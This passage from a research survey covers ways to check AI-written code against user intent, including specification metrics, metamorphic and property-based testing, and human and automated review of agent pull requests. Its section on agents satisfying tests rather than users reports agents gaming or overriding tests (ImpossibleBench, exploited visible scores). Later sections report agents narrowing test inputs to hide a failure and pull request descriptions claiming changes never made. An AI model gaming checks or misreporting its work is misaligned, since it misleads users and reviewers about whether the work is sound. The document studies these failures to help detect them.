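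Soundness has a similar weakness. "The result has three records" is sound on our one test and false for almost any other list.

Even so, the measure can catch mistakes that people miss. Lahiri applied it to 64 specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. One task was to find the numbers that two arrays share. GPT-4's specification required only that every returned number be in both arrays and that none repeat. Human reviewers had labelled it strong, but it scored only 0.6. For the arrays 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the answer should be 4 and 5, but the specification also accepts 4 alone. The tool also exposed errors in the tests, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

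It's hard to get specifications that are both correct and good at rejecting faulty programs. When Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 for complete postconditions on 164 Python problems, 63% were correct, and the correct ones rejected 85% of faulty programs on average. When they asked for postconditions covering one aspect of a function, 77% were correct, but these rejected only 52%.

### Specifications that verify but say too little

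Many tools judge a specification by whether a verifier can prove that the code satisfies it. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java functions that had passed this test, nearly all written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition.

Other functions had specifications that required very little. One function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. Its specification required a lower-case letter to become a capital letter, but not the matching one, so it would accept a program that turned "a" into "Q". It also had a precondition that excluded characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepted the specification because the function satisfied it.

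Spec-Harness measures soundness and completeness separately for the precondition and the postcondition. An agent that sees the four scores can tell which part to change and whether to make it stricter or looser. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications had a postcondition that accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

Houdini, the tool that guesses conditions and deletes those a checker refutes, shows how misleading verification can be. On the easier of two benchmarks, it produced a verified specification for 94% of the functions, but only 2% met both thresholds. The checker never refuted a guessed precondition, so contradictory ones accumulated until no input satisfied them all, and a verifier can prove anything about a function with no valid inputs.

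The scores are also useful as feedback. When Codex, running GPT-6.1 Sol, received them while it worked, the share of functions for which its specification met both thresholds rose from 60% to 75% on the easier benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the harder one. The researchers used separate tests for the final scores. Claude Code improved too, from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, but fewer of its specifications passed the verifier.

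These scores are only a rough guide. They matched the judgment of two human raters for 67 of 100 specifications. They also depend on a trusted program to supply the correct outputs, and the contact list's owner doesn't have such a program. If somebody used Program C as the trusted program, Spec-Harness would give full marks to a specification that requires removing both of Ben's records.

### Cross-checking code, comments and specifications

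Without a trusted program to compare against, a tool can at least check whether different accounts of the same program agree. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) compares the code, an English comment describing it, and its annotations, which are formal preconditions and postconditions. It checks each pair in both directions, for a total of six checks.

A verifier does one of the six checks by proving that the code satisfies the annotations. For the other five, GPT-4 sees only one of the three items and reconstructs another from it, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. If the annotations for the contact list said only that no address repeats, GPT-4 might write a program that returns an empty list. That program's output would differ from the original program's, and Clover would reject the annotations as too weak.

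Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 textbook programs. It accepted 45 of the correct versions when each check had one attempt, and 52 when each had ten. They also made four wrong variants of each program by changing one or two of the three items. The code in every variant still satisfied the annotations, so a verifier alone would have accepted all 240, but Clover rejected them all.

The Clover paper leaves out variants in which the code, comment and annotations are all wrong, because if all three change and still agree, they form a correct answer to some other problem. That is true, but an agent that misreads a request also solves some other problem. Program C, a comment that it "deletes every customer whose address appears more than once", and a matching postcondition would all agree. Clover can find the error only if the comment comes from the user and is precise enough to determine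 the output, and "remove the duplicate customers" is not precise enough.

Reading the request first can also bias a model's comparison. After reading a request to sort a list, the model may interpret the specification as describing sorting even when it doesn't. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses one model to describe the specification in plain English without seeing the request, and a second to compare that description with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the first model described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", which made the mistake obvious.

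They tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. The score was the average of the share of faithful specifications accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected. claimcheck scored between 88% and 93%, depending on the language. A single model that saw both the request and the specification scored between 80% and 84%, or between 83% and 89% when it got the same advice on what to look for. This advantage may not last, because in a variant where the second model also saw the specification, the strongest model did about as well without the blind description.

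The requests in this test were careful descriptions of textbook programs and mathematics problems. If the prompt were loose, the second model could reasonably accept a description of Program A, B or C. The blind description may then be more useful to the owner, who would see that the program "deletes every record whose address appears more than once" and remember that Ben's record should stay.

### When one model writes everything

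If a model misreads a request and then writes the specification, code and tests, all three will agree with each other and be wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without an independent reference, AI "review checks code against itself". In its small experiments with planted bugs, every model missed a violation of a rule for assigning codes to medical diagnoses, and some confidently stated the wrong convention for aircraft fuel reserves. Executable specifications caught the medical error. The paper recommends writing such specifications before the code, but this helps only if they draw on something besides the model's own reading of the request.

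Code can mislead a model that is writing a specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a request together with code that didn't fulfil it, so a faithful specification should conflict with the code. Only about a quarter of all the specifications were correct, and a third to a half of those with valid syntax. GPT-5.5 did only slightly better overall than the other two models.

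Having a separate session write the specification without seeing the code can catch fewer bugs. Endres and colleagues found that GPT-4 caught 35 bugs without seeing the faulty code and 47 when it saw it. They suspect that comments in real projects leave out too much, so a model needs the code to write a usable condition. A separate session also doesn't help if the model reads the request the same way again, and different models share many of the same mistakes.

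*AfterVibe* (2026) describes a tool that recovers an English specification after a coding session and counts it as correct if a model can regenerate equivalent code from it. This is a sensible way to check that the specification preserves what the program does, but it doesn't check whether the program matches the user's intent, because an accurate description of Program C would pass.

Attacking the specification is more promising. *SWE-Proof* (2026) says, "A specification that verifies its own reference implementation has established almost nothing." It therefore has an agent write other programs, looking for a wrong one that the verifier accepts. An agent attacking our perfect-scoring specification would probably soon produce the program that keeps everyone's oldest record. Somebody would then have to decide whether that program is wrong. In one SWE-Proof task, an attacker's program that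 passed the verifier turned out to be a legitimate alternative, because it also passed the project's hidden tests. The contact list has no hidden tests, so the attack would end with a good question for the owner.

The circularity objection is weaker when the request is clear. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports that its tool's specifications matched the description in 97.4% of benchmark problems. A language model acting as judge accepted seven wrong specifications, and tests on random inputs caught two of them. But the owner's prompt is much less precise than the benchmark descriptions.

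### When a specification is easier to judge than code

A common reply to the objection is that people can check the specification themselves, because it is much shorter than the code. This works well when a result is easy to describe but hard to compute. To specify sorting, for example, we only need to say that the output has the same elements as the input and is in order, whatever algorithm the program uses.

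*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a language in which people write only specifications, and a model writes the code and the proofs. To stop the model from making any decisions about the output, the language requires a proof that the specification allows only one output for each input. Formally, if φ(*x*, *o*₁) and φ(*x*, *o*₂) are both true, then *o*₁ = *o*₂.

Our specification with the perfect completeness score fails this condition, because it allows both R2, R4, R5 and R1, R3, R5. To meet the condition, somebody would have to decide which record to keep and what order to put the records in, even though the owner doesn't care about the order. But meeting it doesn't show that those decisions are right, since a specification of Program C can be just as unambiguous.

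The specifications weren't always much shorter than the code, either.

| Program | Lines of specification | Code by Claude Fable 5.1 | Code by GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 76 |
| File compressor | 81 | 448 | 72 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 257 | 187 |

These are the models' first working versions. The specification of Djinnlang's own compiler took 4,088 lines, and the code took 4,715. Henniger and colleagues say they repeated themselves on purpose, because lines that contradict each other make the specification impossible to satisfy, which reveals a mistake. They found four errors in their draft because the model couldn't complete the proofs. But a person who misunderstands the task may repeat the same misunderstanding on every line.

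The length of a specification probably depends on what the program is for. Much of an ordinary business program consists of separate decisions, such as how to word each error message and which customers get special treatment. A full specification has to list those decisions too, so it saves the reader little work.

Even a short specification can be hard to judge. GPT-4's specification for shared numbers had only two conditions, but the reviewers missed that it allowed an incomplete answer. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 80 flawed reference specifications in a benchmark for verified code. In 48 of them, the author had expressed the idea incorrectly in the formal language Lean, for example by writing "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". Claude's specifications had few errors of this kind and mostly failed because they left out constraints, which readers may find harder to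 notice than a plainly wrong condition.

The owner can't read Lean or Dafny, so the practical choice is between an English summary and examples. "Keep the newest record for each address, ignoring capitals" is a good summary of Program B, and the owner could immediately say whether capitals should matter. But it doesn't mention the refund note on Ben's older record. The owner would be more likely to think of the note if the tool also listed the records the program was about to delete.

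## Testing behaviour when nobody has written the right answers

The owner knows what should happen to Ben's two records, but can't say which of 40,000 contacts should remain. Software testers call this the oracle problem. They faced it long before AI wrote code, and they have four main ways to test a program without knowing the right output. Each replaces the missing answer with an assumption about what people want.

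| Technique | What the tester supplies | What the test reports | Assumption about intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Characterisation testing | The present program and some inputs | Later outputs that differ from today's | People want today's behaviour |
| Differential testing | Two programs, or two versions of one, and some inputs | Inputs on which they disagree | Both are right where they agree |
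| Metamorphic testing | A program, an input and a way to alter the input | Pairs of outputs that break an expected relation | The alteration should affect the output only in the expected way |
| Property-based testing | A program, a general rule and a recipe for random inputs | An input on which the program breaks the rule | The rule should hold for every valid input |

### Freezing what the program does now

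To write a characterisation test for Program A, a tester runs it on the five records, saves the result (R1, R2, R3 and R5) and compares the output of every later version with it. If an agent tidies up the code and accidentally drops Cy from the result, the test fails. Nobody has to decide what the program should do, so a computer can produce thousands of these tests with little effort.

But the test also fails when an agent replaces Program A with Program B, which the owner prefers. If the business had started with Program C, the test would pass only if both of Ben's records were lost. A mined rule has the same weakness. A saved result has the advantage of applying only to its own list, but it is harder to interpret than a rule because "expected four records, got three" doesn't show what changed or why.

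These tests work best when a change isn't supposed to affect behaviour, for example when an agent makes a program faster. Any failure is then worth investigating. When the owner has asked for different behaviour, some of the old tests should fail, and somebody has to work out which ones.

### Comparing two versions

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and reports where their outputs differ. On the five records, only Program A keeps R1 and R3, and only Program B keeps R4, so the owner can look at just these three records. The two programs can be successive versions of one program or independent attempts at the same task. In both cases, matching outputs are only weak evidence of correctness, because both programs may contain the same fault.

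Programs may also differ only on inputs that nobody tries. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such inputs whenever somebody proposes a change to a Python project. The changed code is often in an internal function that outside code isn't supposed to call, so the tool first traces which public functions lead to it. It then gives a language model the diff and this information, and asks for tests that would expose a difference.

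DiffTestGen runs each test on the code before and after the change. It counts a difference if the outputs differ, if only one version stops with an error, or if the two stop with different kinds of error. It also repeats each test and discards those that give unstable results. To see how much of the change the tests have reached, it calculates

union coverage = (changed lines run in the old version + changed lines run in the new one) / (all changed lines in both versions).

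If some changed lines haven't run, DiffTestGen shows the model an earlier test that came close to them and asks for better ones.

DiffTestGen found a difference in behaviour in 78.2% of 463 pull requests from four projects. In a comparison on 439 of them, it found differences in 350, while an earlier tool, Testora, found them in 251. Letting Testora write almost five times as many tests raised its total only to 277, so knowing how to reach the changed code helped more than writing more tests. DiffTestGen cost about four cents and took 16 minutes per pull request.

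Most of these differences were probably intended, since people usually change code to change what it does. Hu and colleagues looked for mistakes in the 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference. They had a language model compare a sample of the differences with the developer's description of each change, and it flagged seven pull requests as having broken something. The researchers confirmed five, two of which the developers had already found and fixed. They didn't check the other 63 by hand, so nobody knows how many mistakes the model missed.

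This check relies on the developer's description as a record of intent. If an agent replaced Program A with Program C and described the change as "deletes all duplicated contacts", Ben's disappearance would match the description.

### Tests that fail before a change and pass after it

DiffTestGen looks for differences so that somebody can inspect them, whereas *ADAPT* (Haratian, Akar and Tüzün, 2026) produces tests to keep in the project so that later changes don't undo the new behaviour. Projects often lack such tests. The paper cites a study of 160 popular GitHub projects in which, on average, 63% of the merged pull requests that changed the program itself didn't change any test files.

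In ADAPT, an agent reads the diff and writes tests that should fail on the old code and pass on the new. A checker runs every test on both versions. If no test passes on the new code, the checker prompts the agent to fix that first. If the tests pass on both versions, it prompts the agent to make them more specific to the change. Once a test succeeds, the checker also lists the changed lines that no successful test has run.

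ADAPT produced at least one successful test for 89.9% of 426 pull requests from 12 Python projects when it used GPT-5 mini, and for 62.0% when it used GPT-4o. BLAST, an earlier tool, did so for 35.4% with GPT-4o. Only 14.8% of the 6,713 tests the agents submitted met the checker's criterion. Four people rated successful tests for a sample of 70 pull requests. They gave GPT-5 mini's tests an average of 4.54 out of 5 for checking behaviour that mattered. In 64% of their comparisons, the generated test covered something the developers' own test missed, and in 78% the developers' test covered something the generated one missed.

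ADAPT doesn't give its agent the description of the problem that the change was meant to solve. Haratian and colleagues write that it treats "the modified implementation as the specification", so its tests are characterisation tests of the new behaviour. That's reasonable for their benchmark, where every change was a fix the project had accepted. But if an agent had replaced Program A with Program C, ADAPT could write a test that requires both of Ben's records to be gone. The test would meet ADAPT's criterion because it would fail on A and pass on C. The researchers acknowledge that this criterion measures "change sensitivity, not PR correctness".

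Either tool could therefore show the owner that Ben is no longer on the list, but somebody still has to say whether the owner wanted that change.

### Relations between outputs

Hardly anyone knows the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but it must equal the sine of π − 1.234, so a program that gives different answers for the two is wrong. T. Y. Chen proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 to use relations like this. The tester runs a program, changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect, runs the program again and compares the two outputs.

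For the contact list, let *S*(*x*) be the set of records that a program keeps from a list *x*. Two relations seem reasonable:

- *S*(*x* in a different order) = *S*(*x*)
- *S*(*x* with different capitals in an address) = *S*(*x*)

Here is what each program keeps when the tester moves R4 ahead of R3, or changes the address in R2 to lower case.

| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
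| The original list | R1, R2, R3, R5 | R2, R4, R5 | R1, R2, R5 |
| R4 moved ahead of R3 | R1, R2, R4, R5 | R2, R4, R5 | R1, R2, R5 |
| R2's address in lower case | R1, R3, R5 | R2, R4, R5 | R5 |

Program A breaks both relations. Program C's output doesn't depend on the order of the list but does depend on capitals. Only Program B satisfies both, and we found this out without anyone having to say what the right list was.

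Somebody still chose the relations, and each one is a claim about what the owner wants. An owner who puts each customer's preferred record first would want the order to matter. If x.org gave ana@x.org and ANA@x.org to different people, capitals should matter too, and Program B would be wrong. Still, most owners could easily say whether the order of their contacts should matter, and their answer would cover every possible list, while an approved example covers only one.

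Two relations were enough here because there were only three programs. If we include all six combinations of ways to compare addresses and choose what to keep, one more program satisfies both relations. It ignores capitals and deletes everyone who appears more than once, which leaves only Cy. We could exclude it with a third relation, which requires that adding another record for a customer never removes that customer from the result. But a program that returns the list unchanged satisfies all three relations, so testers also need ordinary postconditions, such as the rule that no address repeats.

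### General rules and random inputs

A property-based test checks a rule, such as a postcondition, on many random valid inputs to find one that breaks it. The rule can also be a metamorphic relation if the test runs the program a second time. Hypothesis, a popular Python library for these tests, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input breaks the rule, Hypothesis looks for a smaller one that also does. If Program A broke the rule about capitals on a long random list, Hypothesis might cut that list down to two records like Ana's.

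Whether the test finds the fault in Program A depends heavily on the recipe for the random inputs. If the recipe generates random eight-letter names, the chance that any two given names match, even ignoring capitals, is 1/26⁸, or about one in 209 billion, so the test would probably never find the fault. If each address instead comes from a pool of three names, each in either lower case or capitals, about 80% of random five-record lists contain a pair like Ana's. The person or agent who writes the recipe therefore has to suspect that capitals are a problem.

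Random lists could also reveal that Program B's result depends on the order of the records. Suppose B keeps whichever record comes first when two records for a customer have the same year. The five records contain no such tie, so B passed our shuffling test, but random lists with only a few different years would soon produce one. Shuffling the list could then change which record B keeps. This may not be a fault, because the owner has never said what to do about ties, but it is worth asking the owner about.

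### Agents that write property-based tests

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, that carries out property-based testing from start to finish. The agent reads a package's code and documentation, looks for rules the code is supposed to follow, writes tests for them and examines each failure. If it classifies a failure as a false alarm, it revises the test. Otherwise, it writes a bug report.

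The agent wrote 984 reports on 100 Python packages, at about $5.56 each. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled after a model had screened out the lowest-ranked fifth. They judged 56% to be genuine bugs, and 32% to be bugs also worth reporting to the maintainers. Under a later scoring scheme, a model gave 21 reports full marks, and 18 of those were genuine. Even experts find it hard to tell what counts as a bug. The two reviewers often disagreed before discussing their answers, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

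The agent found a real bug in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never produce negative random numbers sometimes did. The maintainers merged a fix. But the agent also tested the sensible-looking rule that Easter falls on a Sunday, and reported a bug when a date library broke it. The library's maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar, though they agreed it was confusing. In another case, the agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary. The name suggests it should, but its maintainer had already told someone else that it wasn't meant to.

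In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including compilers and databases. They sampled 30 of the failures the agent's tests produced and judged nine (30%) to be real bugs. This rate is not directly comparable with Maaz and colleagues' 56%, because they sampled reports the agent had already decided were bugs.

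Filtering made a big difference in a separate search for bugs, in which another agent discarded likely false alarms and the researchers read and reproduced the failures they chose to report. They filed 180 reports, of which the maintainers confirmed 109, rejected three and had yet to rule on 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. Only 24 of the 180 reports concerned crashes or similar failures. The rest concerned wrong results, which a tester can recognize only with some idea of the right ones. For example, the manual for the database ArangoDB describes a function that replaces one piece of text with another. When given an empty text to search, the function returned no value instead of the empty text. The developers merged a fix the next day.

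The manual was essential to finding that bug. Naziri and colleagues estimate that 78% of the agent's tests were based on rules stated in the documentation and 14% on rules in the code. The contact list has no manual, so an agent would have to rely on the code and its comments. These studies are therefore good evidence that agents can check software against its documentation, but much weaker evidence that they can check software nobody specified.

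Agents can also make a failing test pass by narrowing its inputs. The agent found and reported a failure in one function of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure. An agent testing Program B might similarly exclude lists with ties. Anyone who relies on such tests should check which inputs they leave out.

### When agents satisfy the tests and not the user

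A program can pass all of a project's tests and still be wrong, so the tests can't replace a specification. Tests written by the agent that wrote the program usually repeat any misreading it made of the task. As *The Specification Spectrum* points out, they also miss any unusual case that both the developer and the model forgot.

Agents also sometimes pass tests without doing what the user asked. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by altering the tests in two existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, while the test requires it to reject 7. The researchers told the agents to follow the written task and not to change the tests. An agent that followed these instructions would fail, so the pass rate measures how often agents put the test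 ahead of the task.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from large software projects in which researchers had altered one expected answer, and 54% of those in which they had added a contradictory check. On short programming puzzles with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9%. Stricter instructions reduced its pass rate on puzzles with contradictory checks from 92% to 1%, but made much less difference on the large projects.

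More recent studies have found similar behaviour. In *Chasing the Public Score* (2026), agents worked on 34 tasks where they could see one score while a hidden score measured how well they had done. They exploited the visible score in 403 of 1,326 runs, or about 30%, and 12 of the 13 agents did so at least once. The more capable agents tended to do it more. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui gave models new problems with no way to get the answer except by working it out. Nearly every model still tried to get it some other way, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks models learn this habit in training, from exercises where the answer was available.

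These rates don't show whether the problem is growing, because each study measured something different. They suggest that agents are most likely to cheat when they can't easily pass the tests honestly. The contact list is an easy task, so honest tests of the wrong behaviour are probably a bigger risk to its owner than cheating.

ImpossibleBench was designed so that its agents knew the written task took priority over the tests. But when a user gives an agent a loose prompt and a few tests, the tests may be better evidence of what the user wants. If the two conflict, the agent can't know which to follow and should ask.

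### Passing tests and mergeable code

Even code that passes honest tests may not be good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, grades an agent's solution by running tests from the project. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written ones, without knowing which were which.

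The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although the projects had merged all of them. After adjusting for this, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

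The contact list's owner wouldn't care about a project's coding style, so part of this gap has little to do with intent. But breaking other code and failing to solve the problem are failures of behaviour, and the tests missed them. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is now well out of date. The agents also had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would. METR suspects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

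Approval by maintainers isn't a perfect standard either. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects merged 73.5% of the changes in which agents reorganized existing code, and many of these added warnings from an automatic code checker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents made to speed up programs. Nine brought no significant gain or made things worse, and nearly half of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached.

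*Merged, Not Measured* also found that the tests passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases it could check. That isn't necessarily a fault for these changes, because a faster program should give the same results as the old one, so an ordinary test should pass on both. But such a test can't show that the program has become faster, and only one in nine of the agents' changes came with a test meant to show that.

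### Better tests

If agents can't see the tests, they can't easily write code just to satisfy them. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced cheating nearly to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks, which were possible. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance and prevented some of the cheating. Letting an agent stop and report that something was wrong with the task also reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

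Hidden tests can check for things that nobody mentioned. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with hidden tests, are broken. Some tests require details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify, some enforce requirements that no agent could reasonably infer, and some accept incomplete work. Another audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, partly because some tests require a piece of code to have exactly the name the original developer gave it. A test of an unstated requirement can be unfair to the agent and still show that a program needs fixing, as with the rules that AM-Bench left out.

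Another remedy is to have someone else write the tests, preferably from the request and without seeing the code. The owner is the best person to do this, because a second model may misread the request in the same way as the first. The owner could write down what should happen to Ana, Ben and Cy before seeing any results. Those three examples would be enough to reject Program C, but they wouldn't test cases that the owner hasn't thought of, such as ties.

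Testers can also use mutation testing, in which they break a program on purpose and check whether the tests detect the faults. The share of planted faults detected measures how sensitive the tests are, much as a completeness score does for a specification. This table shows four faults in Program B and three small tests, each with the newest record as its expected result.

| Fault planted in Program B | Input R3, R4 | Input R1, R2 | Input R4, R3 |
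| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats capitals as different | missed | caught | missed |
| Keeps the oldest record | caught | caught | caught |
| Keeps the last record on the list | missed | missed | caught |
| Deletes every repeated record | caught | caught | caught |

The test with Ben's records in their original order catches two of the four faults. Adding Ana's records catches a third, and repeating the test with Ben's records reversed catches the fourth. A report that every test had passed would not have led anyone to try reversing Ben's records.

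But a perfect score doesn't show that the program is right. If the tests require Program C to delete both of Ben's records, a planted fault that kept his newest record would fail them, even if keeping it were correct.

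## How human reviewers judge AI-written changes

Tests can show what a program does, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept it, and on a shared project that is the reviewer's job. Suppose an agent has replaced Program A with Program B, and the contact list's owner asks a friend who can program to review the pull request before anyone runs Program B on the real list.

The friend has up to four sources of information. The diff shows every line that changed, but not which changes the owner asked for. The agent's description is easier to read but may be wrong or incomplete. The tests show what their writer expected the code to do, and the agent may have written them. Only the conversation contains the owner's own words, and a pull request doesn't normally include it.

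The choices the agent rejected may not appear in any of these. *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (2026) notes that assistants often explain what their code does but not which alternatives they considered. The description of Program B might read "keeps the newest record for each customer", which is accurate but doesn't mention that the program will delete the refund note on Ben's older record.

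### How much review happens

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 pull requests that coding agents made to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The pull requests came from AIDev, a public dataset of agents' work. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and another 22.7% were reviewed only by other agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

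These figures probably overstate the neglect, because a maintainer can read a change and approve it without commenting. People don't seem to neglect agents' work more than human work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

People comment differently on agents' work. In those projects, 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues counted most of the rest as direct human review, but this category includes comments as short as "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A recorded human review therefore doesn't show that anyone considered whether the user wanted the change. People who do review agents' work may have more to discuss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic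 Code Review* (2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

AI reviewers may also look for different things from human reviewers. At Meta, *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.1% of human review comments that had led to fixes concerned security, compared with 2.0% of a random sample of AI comments. A fairer comparison is with the AI comments that authors had acted on, of which 20.1% concerned security.

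### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, both 2026) report on the same survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed more than 20 AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| Respondents who said they would | Human-written | AI-written |
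| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve mainly because they had reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests covered the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Block a change if they couldn't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve it anyway and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Pause a review because it was unclear who owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |
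| Probably accept a reorganization of the code that passed its tests and claimed to change no behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |

Respondents also said that when an agent wrote the change, they more often run or inspect the tests but less often treat them as sufficient. These answers are consistent because a test can help a reviewer investigate a program even if the test reflects the agent's own misreading. Respondents gave higher priority to running the code and lower priority to working out its purpose from the description. One explained, "With AI-generated code there's no author intent to appeal to."

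This caution takes time, and 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review now that AI-written ones are common. Many ration their attention, with 64.9% saying they were more likely to put off an AI-written change if its description was vague or generic.

The survey measures what reviewers say, and they may be less strict in practice. It always asked about accepting AI-written changes second, and only that version of the question mentioned further human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps on that question as upper limits. They also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

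*To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 860 developers at Microsoft, who asked for tools that show where their output came from and how uncertain it is.

### When the description is wrong

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, looked for descriptions that didn't match their changes in 23,247 pull requests from AIDev. They gave each one the score

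*s* = 0.3*s*ₛ + 0.4*s*_f + 0.3*s*ₜ,

where *s*ₛ measures whether the description is long enough for the size of the change, *s*_f whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed, and *s*ₜ whether its wording suits the type of task. They flagged scores below 0.61, which picked out 406 pull requests, or 1.7%.

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand. In that sample, 74% of the flagged descriptions were misleading, but the score flagged only 55% of the misleading ones. If the same rates held for the whole set, the 406 flagged descriptions would imply about 550 misleading ones (406 × 0.742 / 0.548), or 2.4% of the set. This estimate is rough because the hand-labelled sample wasn't a simple random one.

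The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% described a change the agent hadn't made, 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% were placeholders or unfinished.

Projects accepted 28.3% of the 406 flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. The rate for flagged pull requests is low largely because of GitHub Copilot, which produced 234 of them. Projects accepted only eight of those, perhaps because many were unfinished drafts. They accepted 107 of the 172 from the other four agents, or 62%, so the overall gap may not mean that reviewers usually notice what was flagged.

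The score also can't detect the mismatches that matter most for intent. If an agent delivered Program C, which loses Ben, and described it as "removes duplicate customers", the length, file type and wording would all be fine.

### Comparing the conversation with the code

Maddila and colleagues built a system called ARCTIC that compares a change with the conversation that produced it. It works in four steps:

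1. A model reads the conversation, any plans and linked tasks, and the change's title, summary and test plan. Without seeing the code change, it lists what the developer wanted and why.
2. Another agent reads the diff, without the conversation or the summary, and lists what changed.
3. A model compares the lists. It marks each intent as met, partly met or unmet, and looks for changes that nobody requested. It counts these against the agent only if they are risky or clearly out of scope.
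4. It gives the change a drift score from 0, for perfect alignment, to 100.

Drift here means any mismatch within one change, whether or not it built up over several rounds.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to keep VIPs and to merge records instead of keeping the newest, but the agent delivers Program B. The first list would include merging and the VIP rule, the second would show that the program keeps the newest record for each address, and comparing them should reveal both failures. If the owner typed only the original sentence, the first list might include "each customer appears once". A model could easily mark Program A as meeting this requirement, although Ana would still appear twice in the customer list.

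The two lists are also not fully separate. The agent may have written the title, summary and test plan after it wrote the code, so any misreading of the request can enter the first list as if it were the developer's intent.

ARCTIC inferred the intents behind 121 AI-written changes. About 88% of the intents it listed matched the true ones, and it found about 88% of the true intents. However, a member of the research team, rather than the developers, decided what the true intents were. When engineers at Meta could vote on the inferred intents, 101 of 112 votes were favourable, though those who voted may not be typical.

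To test the drift score, the researchers compared it with human ratings of 118 changes. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement. This measure weights errors by the square of their size, so being one band away from the human rating counts one-sixteenth as much as being four bands away. ARCTIC's band matched the human rating exactly for 64.4% of the changes.

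| Drift, according to the human raters | Score | Changes | ARCTIC chose this band | Share of ARCTIC's labels for this band that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0–10 | 24 | 20 | 95% |
| Minor | 11–25 | 18 | 14 | 58% |
| Moderate | 26–50 | 20 | 7 | 33% |
| Significant | 51–75 | 25 | 9 | 47% |
| Major | 76–100 | 31 | 26 | 79% |

The boundary between minor and moderate drift matters because authors can use a low score to approve their own changes without waiting for a colleague. ARCTIC labelled 24 changes as minor drift, and 10 of these labels were wrong. It mislabelled only four changes that had no drift, so at least six of the ten had moderate drift or worse.

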